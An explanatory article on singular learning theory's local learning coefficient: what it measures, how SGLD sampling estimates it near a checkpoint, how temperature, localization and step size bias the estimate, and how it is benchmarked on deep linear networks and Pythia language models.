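# Estimating local learning coefficients for billion-parameter language models

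## What is the local learning coefficient?

The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures how tightly the loss constrains the parameters of a trained model. It comes from singular learning theory (SLT), which Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning in models, such as neural networks, where many parameter settings give the same predictions. Researchers began estimating the LLC for neural networks in 2023 and have since done so for language models with billions of parameters.

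A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model is a neural network that takes text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. Training starts from random parameters and lowers the loss by gradient descent, a long series of small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss on one batch of text. Developers often save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training.

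The loss can be pictured as height above the space of all parameter settings. This is an ordinary landscape when there are two parameters, and people still speak of valleys and basins when there are a billion horizontal directions. A checkpoint is one point in the landscape, and λ describes the landscape immediately around it. If the parameters can move in some direction with little or no change in the loss, the landscape is degenerate there, and more degeneracy means a lower λ.

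### The volume law

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define λ through volume. Take a local minimum of the loss and a ball around it small enough that no point in the ball has a lower loss. Choose a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of all the parameter settings in the ball whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than ε. As ε goes to zero, this volume shrinks according to the law

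V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the LLC, and m, a whole number no smaller than 1, is its multiplicity. When m = 1 the logarithm drops out, and cutting the tolerance by a factor of 100 cuts the volume by a factor of 100^λ. There is an equivalent reading in bits: once ε is small, halving it costs about λ more bits of precision in the description of the parameters. A model with a high λ needs its parameters set precisely.

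Three losses with two parameters show the range. Each is zero at the origin and negative nowhere.

For a bowl-shaped loss, w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ = 1.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) uses the example of a valley, with loss (w₁ + w₂)². The data constrain only the sum of the two parameters, so raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged, and a whole line of settings is optimal. The region with loss below ε is a strip along that line with a width proportional to √ε, so λ = 1/2.

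The loss w₁²w₂⁴ has a more degenerate minimum. It is zero along both axes and extremely flat near the origin. On the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1, the area with loss below ε is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2). The first term dominates when ε is small, so λ = 1/4.

The differences become large very quickly. The areas below are for the same square, whose total area is 4.

| Loss | λ | Area at ε = 10⁻⁴ | Area at ε = 10⁻⁸ |
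|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | 1 | 0.0003 | 0.00000003 |
| (w₁ + w₂)² | 1/2 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/4 | 0.76 | 0.08 |

The multiplicity m matters when two constraints tie. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), an introduction for mathematicians, gives the example w₁²w₂². Here λ is 1/2, as in the valley, but m is 2, so the low-loss area is of order ε^(1/2) · log(1/ε), somewhat larger than the valley's. Most applied work ignores m because a logarithm changes slowly.

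### Why counting flat directions is not enough

For a model with d parameters, λ is at most d/2. A smooth loss has zero slope at its minimum, so near the minimum it rises no faster than a multiple of the squared distance. The region with loss below ε must therefore contain a ball whose radius is proportional to √ε. The volume of this ball scales as ε^(d/2), so the exponent λ for the whole region cannot exceed d/2. A quadratic bowl reaches this limit, and statisticians call models that reach it everywhere regular. Classical statistics assumes regularity, so each parameter adds one half to λ. Neural networks are singular, and Watanabe (2022), in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics*, reviews the proof that λ then falls below d/2 where the loss has flat directions.

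The obvious shortcut would be to count the directions in which the loss curves upward and divide by two. This works for the valley. It fails in general, because a direction with no curvature may still not be free. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, work through several cases. A parameter that enters the loss as w² adds 1/2 to λ, one that enters as w⁴ adds 1/4, and one that the model does not use adds nothing, so w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ has λ = 1. Now compare w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ with w₁²w₂⁴. At the origin the second derivatives of both are all zero, and a count of flat directions gives two in each case. Yet λ is 1/2 for the first and 1/4 for the second. (Contributions add only when the loss is a sum of separate parts. For a product of separate parts, Watanabe's rule is to take the smallest, which is how w₁²w₂⁴ comes to 1/4.)

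λ does not depend on how steep the sides of the basin are. The loss a·w₁² + b·w₂² + c·w₃² has λ = 3/2 for any positive a, b and c, because widening the basin changes the constant in the volume law but not the exponent. This differs from the older idea that good solutions lie in "flat" or "broad" basins. One advantage of λ is that it stays the same under any smooth, invertible change of coordinates, as Lau and colleagues prove. Measures based on curvature can change even when the network's output does not, because many networks allow one layer's weights to be scaled up and the next layer's scaled down with no effect on the output.

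That invariance holds only in the limit as ε approaches zero. Every practical estimate uses a nonzero tolerance, where the constant c also matters.

### Loss against complexity

Bayesian learning keeps a probability distribution over all parameter settings instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior distribution and reweights each setting by the probability it assigned to the observed data, which gives the posterior. After n data points, this weight is proportional to e^(−nL) for a setting with average loss L.

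A region of parameter space can win a large share of the posterior in two ways: by reaching a low loss, or by having a lot of volume close to its lowest loss. Settings whose losses differ by much less than 1/n get almost equal weight, so the volume that counts is roughly V(1/n), or n^(−λ) if one ignores the logarithm. Multiplying the two factors and taking the negative logarithm gives the region's score:

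n·L + λ·log n

The region with the lowest score, known as the free energy, holds most of the posterior. Watanabe proved the full formula, which also contains a term −(m−1)·log log n and a random remainder that stays bounded as n grows. He also showed that, under the same conditions, a Bayesian learner's expected loss on new data exceeds the best achievable loss by about λ/n. In theory, then, among solutions that fit equally well, those with smaller λ should do better on new data.

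The first term grows in proportion to n, while the second grows only with log n. When n is small, the posterior can concentrate around a less accurate solution with a small λ rather than a more accurate one with a large λ. As n grows, accuracy matters more, and the posterior moves to the region around the more accurate solution.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) studies a case where the loss and λ are both known exactly. The network is trained to reconstruct six inputs after compressing them into two hidden dimensions. In one solution, its weights form a regular pentagon and represent only five of the inputs. In another, they form a hexagon and represent all six. The pentagon has a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and λ = 8.5. A dimension count predicts this difference of 1.5 in λ, since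 the hexagon fixes three more parameters and each adds one half to λ.

With 100 data points, the two leading terms sum to 39.1 for the pentagon and 44.0 for the hexagon, so the posterior favors the pentagon. With 1,000, the sums are 117.1 and 106.9, so it favors the hexagon. Based on these terms alone, the switch happens near n = 445, though the omitted constants would shift it. Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior and confirmed that the main transition the theory predicts occurs.

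"Complexity" here means complexity for a given architecture on given data. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a contrived model, w⁸·f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸)·f₂(x), where f₁ is the identity function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The lookup table is far more complicated by any ordinary standard, but its λ is 1/16, against 1/2 for the identity, because the model equals the lookup table at w = 0 and the eighth power makes it insensitive to w near there. They suspect, though nobody has proved, that λ tracks ordinary complexity better in real networks, whose parameters act more like source code than like a weight that blends two fixed functions.

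### From Bayesian learning to gradient training

The trade-off between loss and λ is a theorem about Bayesian learning. Whether it carries over to gradient training is a conjecture.

The posterior covers the whole parameter space at once, and its transitions happen as the amount of data grows, whereas gradient descent follows a single path from a random start as the number of steps grows. Watanabe's theorem doesn't imply that this path visits the regions the posterior would favour, or visits them in the same order. Chen and colleagues call the conjecture that a transition of the Bayesian posterior underlies each sudden transition in gradient training the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. Their evidence is suggestive, but it comes from one very small network, the same six-input one. When they trained it by gradient descent, the loss fell in steps, and the estimated λ tended to jump upward at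 each drop.

Levine lists the missing connection among his open problems and points to a difficulty that comes before any proof. In deep linear networks, a simplified type whose training dynamics mathematicians can solve exactly, the long flat stretches of the loss curve occur near saddle points. Some directions lead downhill from a saddle, so the set of parameter settings with loss no more than ε above the saddle's does not shrink to nothing as ε does, and the definition of λ breaks down. A checkpoint from the middle of training may have the same problem, because it is not guaranteed to be a minimum of the loss.

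A smaller gap is that the theorem needs a technical condition on how much the log-likelihood ratio varies between data points. The condition holds automatically when the model can represent the true distribution exactly, but Lau and colleagues write that it is unclear how reasonable the assumption is for real data.

The theory gives a reason to look at λ during training, but we need experiments to find out whether λ tracks anything.

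### Why measure it in a language model?

The loss is a poor guide to what a network has learned. As Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) explain in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, a network can reach the same loss by memorizing its training examples, which uses a large share of its weights, or by finding a general rule, which uses fewer. The two networks may behave quite differently on unfamiliar inputs, and λ should distinguish them, because the one that found a general rule leaves more of its parameters free.

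Researchers hope for something similar in training runs. A language model's loss is an average over many predictions, so its curve can decline smoothly while a particular mechanism forms inside the network. If that mechanism changes how many parameters the data constrain, λ should change even where the loss curve shows no sign of it. Hoogland and colleagues, who found stages of this sort in small transformers (the standard architecture for language models), stress that the method requires no prior idea of what to look for. The usual alternative is a progress measure, and researchers can design one only after working out the mechanism it tracks. However, a change in λ does not identify its cause. Ji and colleagues make the same point, and add that a reliable link between geometry and mechanism would help researchers monitor how capabilities develop in large models.

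Calculating λ exactly requires algebraic geometry and is feasible only for small or specially structured models. For other models, researchers estimate λ by randomly perturbing the parameters near a checkpoint and averaging the rise in loss.

Researchers also need checkpoints to follow the estimate through training, but most developers release only the finished model. Much of the work therefore uses Pythia, a family of open language models from the research group EleutherAI. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the Pile, a public collection of mostly English text. They also trained a second model of each size on a version of the Pile with near-duplicates removed. The family later gained smaller models, including one with 14 million parameters that *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) used to study how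 attention heads specialize.

Each Pythia model in the original release has 154 checkpoints: the untrained network, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and every thousandth step to 143,000, by which point the model has processed about 300 billion tokens. Biderman and colleagues compared other model families using the model with the fewest checkpoints in each. The highest count was 30, and Meta's OPT had two. All the Pythia models read the same data in the same order, so differences between two sizes at a given step can't be due to the text they have seen.

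Biderman and colleagues report that after 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, the models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose terms were common in the training data. The smaller models largely showed no such shift.

The spacing of the checkpoints limits what anyone can detect. Each step processes about 2.1 million tokens, and after the early phase neighbouring checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, so a change that begins and ends within that interval will look like a jump or go undetected. A second limit is that the true value of λ is unknown for every large transformer. For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the largest Pythia for which Urdshals and colleagues report estimates, the bound of d/2 implies only that λ is below 3.45 billion.

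## How is it estimated by sampling?

Nobody can directly measure a volume in a billion dimensions. If the volume law holds, λ can instead be calculated from the average rise in loss over random parameter settings near a checkpoint, as long as the sampling favors low loss in a known way.

### From volume to average loss

Let w* be the checkpoint's parameters and K(w) = L(w) − L(w*) the rise in loss from w* to another setting w. Suppose for now that w* is a minimum, that we know the loss exactly, and that V(ε) = c·ε^λ with no logarithmic factor. Then the volume of settings whose rise lies in a narrow interval around t is proportional to the derivative V′(t), and so to t^(λ−1).

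Now draw settings with probability density proportional to e^(−nβK(w)). Here n is the number of data points, and nβ, the inverse temperature, is the weight given to the loss. A low nβ means a high temperature, at which high-loss settings turn up more often. The chance of drawing a rise close to t is proportional to the volume of the slice times its weight:

t^(λ−1) · e^(−nβt)

This is a gamma distribution with mean λ/(nβ). Multiplying the mean by nβ recovers the exponent:

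λ = nβ · (E[L(w)] − L(w*))

where E is the average over the draws. The constant c has dropped out.

Temperature matters even in this ideal case, because most landscapes follow the volume law only when ε is small. For w₁²w₂⁴ on the same square as before, where λ is 1/4, the right-hand side of the formula is 0.20 at nβ = 100 and 0.246 at nβ = 1,000,000.

### Why β is proportional to 1/log n

Researchers can measure only the average loss over n examples, L_n, which differs from the true average L by chance. Watanabe (2012) showed in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* that, near a minimum, n times the measured rise in loss equals nK plus or minus a random term of order √(nK). Where nK is around 1, the noise is as large as the signal. Sampling at a higher temperature (a smaller β) helps because typical draws then have a larger nK, near λ/β, and the noise is smaller relative to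 the rise. But if the temperature is too high, the draws leave the region where the volume law holds.

As n grows, then, β should go to zero while nβ still goes to infinity. The choice β = β₀/log n, for any positive constant β₀, does both. Watanabe's main theorem covers this choice, and in terms of the estimate λ̂ it becomes

λ̂ = nβ · (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)) = λ + U·√(λβ/2) + terms of order β

Here w* is a minimum of the true loss, and U is a random quantity with mean zero that approaches a Gaussian as n grows. The error shrinks slowly, since going from a thousand examples to a billion only triples log n. But the random term is small relative to λ when λ is large. With λ = 1,000, a million examples and β = 1/log n, it is typically at most about 0.6% of λ, provided the model can represent the true distribution.

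The value 1/log n comes from Watanabe's original purpose, computing the free energy. Let F(β) be minus the logarithm of the average of e^(−nβL_n(w)) over the prior. Then F(0) = 0, F(1) is the free energy, and the slope of F at any β is the average of nL_n(w) at that temperature. By the mean value theorem, the slope at some β* between 0 and 1 equals F(1) − F(0), so the average at β* is exactly the free energy. This β* is unique because the average falls as β rises. To leading order, the average is nL_n(w*) + λ/β and the free energy is nL_n(w*) + λ·log n, so the two agree when β = 1/log n.

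This greatly reduces the computation needed for the free energy. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2015) explains that the method of power posteriors requires considerable computation, whereas Watanabe's method needs only one temperature. The exact constant is unimportant when estimating only λ. Watanabe also gives a version that doesn't need the baseline L_n(w*). It samples at two inverse temperatures, β₁ and β₂, and divides the difference between the two averages of nL_n by 1/β₁ − 1/β₂.

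Work on language models departs far from this recipe. For a million examples, the recipe gives nβ = n/log n, or about 72,000, but Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, report using nβ = 10 for the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia. They explain that the sampler behaves better at temperatures other than 1/log n, and that the theorem allows any β₀. The theorem does allow this, but it holds β₀ fixed as n grows, so nβ grows too. The recipe would give an nβ of 10 for only about 36 examples. If nβ stays at 10, adding data removes the noise, but the estimate converges to the average rise at that temperature rather than to λ.

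### Keeping the draws near the checkpoint

Without some restriction, the draws could end up at entirely different solutions. The cleanest remedy would be to sample only inside a small ball around w*, but a hard boundary is awkward for a sampler in high dimensions. Lau and colleagues replaced it with a pull toward the checkpoint that strengthens with distance. The density they sample is the localized tempered posterior:

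p(w) ∝ exp( −nβ·L_n(w) − (γ/2)·‖w − w*‖² )

The localization strength γ sets how strongly each parameter is pulled toward its trained value. If the loss were perfectly flat, each parameter would vary around that value with standard deviation 1/√γ, which is 0.058 for γ = 300.

This replacement leaves a gap in the theory because Watanabe's theorem assumes a bounded region, and a Gaussian is unbounded. Lau and colleagues can show that the average loss under the new density yields some coefficient. They conjecture that this coefficient equals the LLC under certain conditions on γ, but nobody has worked out those conditions. The local theory also requires that no equally good setting nearby be more degenerate than w*. If there were one, its larger volume would dominate the average, and the estimate would describe that setting instead.

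### The algorithm

To draw from this density, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is gradient descent with added noise. Each step changes the parameters as follows:

w_(t+1) = w_t − (h/2)·[ nβ·∇L_batch(w_t) + γ·(w_t − w*) ] + √h·z_t

Here h is the step size, ∇L_batch is the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of data, and z_t is fresh Gaussian noise with variance 1 for every parameter. The gradient pushes the parameters toward lower loss, the γ term pulls them back toward the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them moving. With exact gradients and very small steps, a chain that converges will visit parameter settings in proportion to the density above.

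The full procedure is short.

1. Copy the checkpoint's parameters and compute the baseline loss L_n(w*).
2. Draw a batch, compute its loss and gradient, and record the loss.
3. Apply the update, and repeat from step 2 for the chosen number of steps. This run is one chain.
4. Discard the early part of the chain, known as burn-in, or keep it if the chain is very short.
5. Average the remaining losses, subtract the baseline and multiply by nβ.
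6. Run several chains from the same checkpoint with different random seeds, and average their estimates.

Discarding the early steps of each chain, called burn-in, keeps them from lowering the average, since every chain starts at w*, where the rise in loss is zero. Lau and colleagues kept only the last tenth of each chain in their tests on deep linear networks. They advise lengthening the chain until the loss is completely flat, because even a slow upward drift can mean a serious underestimate.

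The estimator multiplies any error in the baseline loss by nβ, so an error of 0.01 shifts the estimate by 0.3 at nβ = 30 and by about 720 at nβ = 72,000. Lau and colleagues compute the baseline on the whole dataset. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025), which compares samplers for this task, uses the loss on the chain's first batch.

There is no proof that the chain converges for neural networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that the existing guarantees for SGLD hold only if the gradient does not grow too fast far from the minimum. The loss of a deep linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, which violates this condition when N exceeds 1. Earlier mathematical work shows that the full-gradient version of the algorithm diverges when the gradient grows faster than linearly. Short local runs still give useful answers in practice, and Hitchcock and Hoogland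 list explaining why as an open problem.

### A worked example

A quadratic loss shows what the estimator returns when the sampler works perfectly. Let the loss rise by ½·μ·u² along each direction, where u is the displacement and μ the curvature. The localized posterior is then a separate Gaussian in each direction, with variance 1/(nβμ + γ). The average rise along that direction is ½·μ/(nβμ + γ). Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

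λ̂ = ½ · Σ nβμ / (nβμ + γ)

Ji and colleagues give an equivalent formula and note that it equals half of what the physicist David MacKay called the effective number of well-determined parameters.

Suppose the loss has curvatures 100, 1 and 0 in three directions. The data constrain the first two, so the true λ is 1. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the first direction contributes ½ · 3000/3300 = 0.45, the second contributes ½ · 30/330 = 0.05, and the third contributes nothing. The estimate is 0.5, half the true value, and longer chains or more data would not change it.

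| nβ | γ | From μ = 100 | From μ = 1 | λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3,000 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 300 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 300 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 30 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 300 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3,000 | 300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Only the ratio γ/(nβ) matters here, and it acts as a soft threshold on curvature. A direction with curvature far above the threshold contributes nearly 1/2, one at the threshold contributes 1/4, and one far below it contributes almost nothing. With nβ = 30 and γ = 300, the threshold is 10. The estimate is worse for directions in which the loss is not quadratic. If the loss rises as u⁴, the direction should add 1/4 to λ, but at these settings it adds about 0.001, because the pull keeps u so small that the loss barely changes.

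A tiny γ would be best if the loss were exactly quadratic. A real loss is only roughly quadratic near the checkpoint, and a weak pull means the draws can leave that region. Raising nβ lowers the threshold without widening the spread, but it creates a problem for the sampler.

### Step size, chain length and preconditioning

In the same example, each SGLD step multiplies the displacement along a direction by 1 − (h/2)(nβμ + γ) before adding noise. If h(nβμ + γ) exceeds 4, the displacement grows without limit. The steepest direction has nβμ + γ = 3,300, so h must stay below about 0.0012. Steps below this limit still inflate each direction's contribution by a factor of 1/(1 − h(nβμ + γ)/4). The estimate is 0.54 instead of 0.50 when h = 0.0001, and rises to 2.65 when h = 0.001, although no model with three parameters can have a λ above 1.5. Small batches also raise the estimate, because their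 gradients add extra noise.

Small steps cause the opposite error, a low estimate, if the chain ends before the samples have spread out fully. The spread along a direction takes roughly 1/(h(nβμ + γ)) steps to build up. At h = 0.0001, that is 3 steps for the steep direction and 30 for the gentle one. Raising nβ makes the steepest direction stiffer, which requires a smaller step and a longer chain.

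Lau and colleagues suggest a check on the step size, borrowed from a related sampler that accepts or rejects each step with a calculated probability. They compute this probability without acting on it, and aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower figure means too much numerical error, so the remedy is a smaller step. (Their appendix advises a larger one, which is the wrong way round.)

The steepest direction limits the step size, while the gentlest determines how long the chain must be. Preconditioning eases this conflict by giving each parameter its own step size. The usual scheme borrows from RMSProp, an optimizer for training neural networks. It keeps a running average v_i of the squared gradient for each parameter i and replaces h with

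h_i = h / (√v_i + a)

where a is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The gradient and the pull are multiplied by h_i/2 and the noise by √h_i, so parameters with large gradients take small steps and the others take larger ones. If the h_i were fixed, the chain would still aim at the same density. Because they change along the way, exact sampling would require a further correction, which implementations commonly omit. The scheme also works parameter by parameter, so it helps less when the steep directions of the loss mix many parameters.

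Hitchcock and Hoogland found that RMSProp preconditioning gave accurate results over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD. They also see it as an advantage that the preconditioned version gives absurd estimates or no number when the step is too large, whereas plain SGLD can give a plausible wrong answer.

### What a language model breaks

The derivation assumed that the checkpoint is a minimum of the loss, but even the last checkpoint of a training run probably isn't one. If the loss has slope g along an otherwise flat direction, the draws shift downhill and that direction contributes −(nβg)²/γ to the estimate. With nβ = 30, γ = 300 and g = 1, this contribution is −3, although a true λ can never be negative.

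Directions in which the loss curves downward also cause problems. At the same settings, a curvature of −5 contributes −0.5, which cancels the contribution of a fully constrained direction. At −10 or below, the pull is too weak to hold the chain, which moves downhill until the loss changes shape. Lau and colleagues list negative estimates among the known failures and suggest smaller steps, shorter chains or a larger γ. The first two risk too little exploration, and too large a γ makes the estimate insensitive to the loss.

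Ji and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the loss to measure how far the perturbed model's predictions diverge from the checkpoint's predictions, rather than from the actual text. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so the checkpoint is a minimum by construction. The drawback is that the result describes how tightly the parameters determine the model's current predictions, regardless of how good those predictions are on real text.

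The theorem also assumes n independent data points, but neighboring tokens in a text depend on one another. We can treat each context (the stretch of text the model processes at once) as a single data point, as Chen and Murfet do. The loss of one data point is then a sum over all its tokens, while training code usually reports an average per token. The sum is larger by a factor of the number of predicted tokens, often in the thousands, so a value of nβ is hard to interpret unless we know which loss it multiplies. Researchers also often estimate λ on the data that trained the model, which involves some double counting. Lau and colleagues saw no harm from this in deep linear networks.

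Chains are also short. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia, Chen and Murfet report 100 steps with nβ = 10, γ = 300 and a step size of 0.0001 or 0.00001. Under the plain SGLD update, the contribution of a direction with little curvature, averaged over all 100 steps, reaches 68% of its equilibrium value with the larger step size and 13% with the smaller one. Steeper directions get closer to equilibrium. An estimate from such a chain therefore depends on the step size and the number of steps as well as on the landscape, and the quadratic formula no longer describes it exactly.

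### An "effective" data distribution

Given all this, it is surprising how sensibly the estimates behave. Hoogland and colleagues speculated that the procedure measures the LLC of a different loss, one for which the checkpoint is a critical point. Chen and Murfet try to work out what that loss might be.

Chen and Murfet begin with the statistics of text, represented as a table with a column for every possible context and a row for every possible continuation, containing the probability of each continuation given each context. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits the table into a sum of simple patterns, which they call modes. Each mode links a group of contexts to a group of continuations and has a strength, its singular value. In text from the Pile, one strong mode links "in response", "in order" and "were subjected" to the continuation "to". Another predicts closing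 brackets. In the simplest case, where a context and a continuation only ever occur together, the strength is the square root of the context's probability. A pairing that makes up one context in 10,000 has strength 0.01, and one in a million has strength 0.001.

Dropping all the modes below some cutoff leaves a simplified version of the language. Chen and Murfet define the effective distribution as the probability distribution closest to the real one among those built from the remaining modes. A model that has learned the common patterns but not the rare ones might be close to a minimum of the loss on this simplified language, even though its loss on real text could still be reduced.

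Their main theorem compares two chains that start at the same checkpoint and receive the same noise, one using real text and the other the effective distribution. Suppose that everywhere the chains go, the gradients of the two losses differ by less than A and the losses themselves by less than B. Let Q be the steepest slope of the loss and M its largest curvature. With a constant step size and enough data, the two estimates then differ, with high probability, by no more than about

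nβ·Q·A / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβ·B

For example, this is 10A + 20B when nβ = 10, γ = 300, Q = 10 and M = 20. If A and B are small, the estimator cannot distinguish the two distributions.

The hard part is showing that A and B are small for a real model, and Chen and Murfet support this with plausibility arguments rather than measurements. One is that a network of limited size can't memorize every rare pairing, so its gradients should hardly respond to the ones it can't memorize. They also acknowledge that the proof may need large batches, whereas SGLD is meant to work with small ones. The theorem also doesn't show that the checkpoint is a minimum of the effective loss. Chen and Murfet say only that this is more reasonable than assuming the checkpoint is a minimum of the real loss.

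The theorem requires M to be less than γ/(nβ), which is 30 at their Pythia settings. They found no measurements of the largest curvature in large transformers, and the figure they cite for comparison, from a small image network, is 150. In the quadratic formula, any direction with curvature below γ/(nβ) contributes less than 1/4. So for a quadratic loss, the theorem applies only where the estimate is less than half the true λ, which excludes the settings at which the estimator would come close to counting the constrained directions.

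The argument's account of temperature may be its more useful part. The bound grows with nβ, so at a higher nβ the two distributions must be more alike before the estimator fails to distinguish them, and the cutoff has to be lower to include weaker modes. In this picture, the estimate reflects only common patterns at low nβ, and rarer ones begin to affect it as nβ rises. Similarly, in the quadratic formula, raising nβ lets directions with less curvature contribute.

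Comparing checkpoints therefore requires keeping nβ and γ the same. Even then, the resolution can still differ between checkpoints, because doubling every curvature has the same effect on the quadratic formula as doubling nβ. In the worked example, doubling the curvatures raises the estimate from 0.50 to 0.56, while the true λ stays at 1.

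## How accurate is the estimator where the true value is known?

Testing the estimator requires a network whose λ we can calculate exactly, and the largest such networks are deep linear networks. A deep linear network multiplies its input by a series of weight matrices, with no nonlinear function between them. Multiplying by the product of those matrices gives the same output, so depth doesn't let the network compute anything that a single matrix can't. But depth changes the loss landscape a great deal, because many sets of matrices have the same product. For example, inserting an invertible matrix after one layer and its inverse before the next leaves the product unchanged.

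In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest λ among all the optimal solutions of a deep linear network, whatever its depth and widths. It simplifies when all N layers have the same width H. If the target matrix has rank r, meaning that its outputs span r independent directions, then

λ = r(2H − r)/2 + (N + 1)(H − r)²/(4N) + a correction between 0 and N/16

An H × H matrix of rank r has r(2H − r) free numbers, and each adds one half to λ. The second term is what λ gains from keeping the rest of the product at zero. It falls from 1/2 per entry with one layer towards 1/4 with many. The table shows the result for width 100 and rank 20.

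| Layers | Parameters | Half the parameters | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 4,200 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 50,000 | 3,560 |
| 40 | 400,000 | 200,000 | 3,440 |

The one-layer model is regular. The 40-layer model has 40 times as many parameters but a lower λ, so an estimator that only tracked the number of parameters would be badly wrong.

### The first tests

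The earliest evidence for the SGLD estimator came from two-parameter models, where it recovered the exact λ, and from networks with about two million parameters, where repeated runs gave similar estimates. Furman and Lau (2024) pointed out in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* that these results did not show that the estimates were accurate for large networks, and used Aoyagi's formula to check. The current version of Lau and colleagues' paper reports tests with identical settings and run counts.

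Each network had a depth and widths drawn at random from a range, and its matrices were filled with Gaussian numbers. Each matrix had a 50% chance of having its rank reduced. The network's own outputs on random inputs served as the training data, so its parameters are an exact minimum of the loss. SGLD started from those parameters, with γ = 1, β = 1/log n, and batches of 500.

| Approximate parameters | Step size | Steps | Data points | Networks |
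|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 54 |

The estimates lie close to the exact values across the whole range. Both papers plot the errors but don't report an average. The estimates were also close when sampling was done around a solution found by training each network with gradient descent, which is closer to how researchers use the method.

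The counts in the last column depend partly on available computing power and partly on how many chains diverged. Furman and Lau used one step size for all the networks in each size class. The acceptance probability, their check on numerical error, was low for some networks, so those estimates are less trustworthy. Larger networks needed smaller steps, so sampler settings tuned on a small model can't be reused on a larger one.

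Comparing estimates with Aoyagi's formula can also make a correct estimate look wrong, because the formula gives the lowest λ among the optimal solutions and a randomly built solution may have a higher one. Suppose two 2 × 2 matrices should multiply to zero. If both are zero, λ is 3/2, which is the formula's value. If the first is zero and the second is invertible, the four entries of the first matrix each add one half, and λ is 2. A perfect estimate at the second solution would therefore look like a 33% overestimate. Lau and colleagues expected such differences to be small in their networks but did not know whether they were.

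Furman and Lau also tested a small nonlinear network with ten inputs, ten outputs and two hidden layers of 20 units. No exact λ was available, so they compared SGLD with an older sampler that uses the full dataset at every step and corrects its numerical errors. The two agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 points, and SGLD was much faster on the large ones. The agreement is good evidence that small batches added little error in this network, but the comparison can't detect an error that both samplers share, such as one caused by the pull towards the starting point.

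### A benchmark with exact answers

Hitchcock and Hoogland removed the ambiguity about which λ to compare with. They use a result by Simon Pepin Lehalleur and Richárd Rimányi that the ranks of all products of consecutive layers determine λ at an optimal solution. They start with matrices whose entries are all 0 or 1 and whose ranks are obvious. To make the network look less artificial, they multiply each matrix on both sides by random invertible matrices, chosen so that neighbouring ones cancel in the product. This changes the weights but none of the ranks, so λ stays the same. They limit how much the invertible matrices can stretch or shrink vectors, to keep the arithmetic stable.

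The tests use two kinds of solution. A "special" solution gives every layer the same low rank as the whole product, which makes it as degenerate as an optimal solution can be, and Aoyagi's formula applies directly. A "generic" solution gives the layers random ranks and is usually less degenerate. Calculating λ for a generic solution requires solving a series of integer optimization problems. Their number grows so fast that the generic tests stop at about 10,000 parameters. The special tests cover four size classes, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, with up to 40 layers.

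The benchmark compares plain SGLD with four variants:

- RMSProp-SGLD gives each parameter its own step size, as the previous section described.
- Adam-SGLD does this too, and also replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones.
- SGHMC (stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo) gives the parameters a velocity and applies friction, so the chain tends to keep moving in the same direction.
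- SGNHT (a stochastic gradient Nosé–Hoover thermostat) adjusts the friction as it runs, to hold the average speed at the level the temperature calls for.

There were 100 test problems. Each test ran one chain of 50,000 steps and kept the last 5,000. The dataset had a million points, γ was 1, and β was 1/log n. Hitchcock and Hoogland repeated the tests over a range of step sizes, because in practice nobody knows the best one in advance.

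They measured accuracy by the relative error, (λ − λ̂)/λ, which is positive when the estimate is too low. They recorded its mean and spread over the networks, and the share of runs that failed numerically. They also checked, for every pair of networks, whether the one with the higher λ got the higher estimate. Guessing would get half of the pairs right. This ordering score matters because most applications compare checkpoints and don't need the absolute value.

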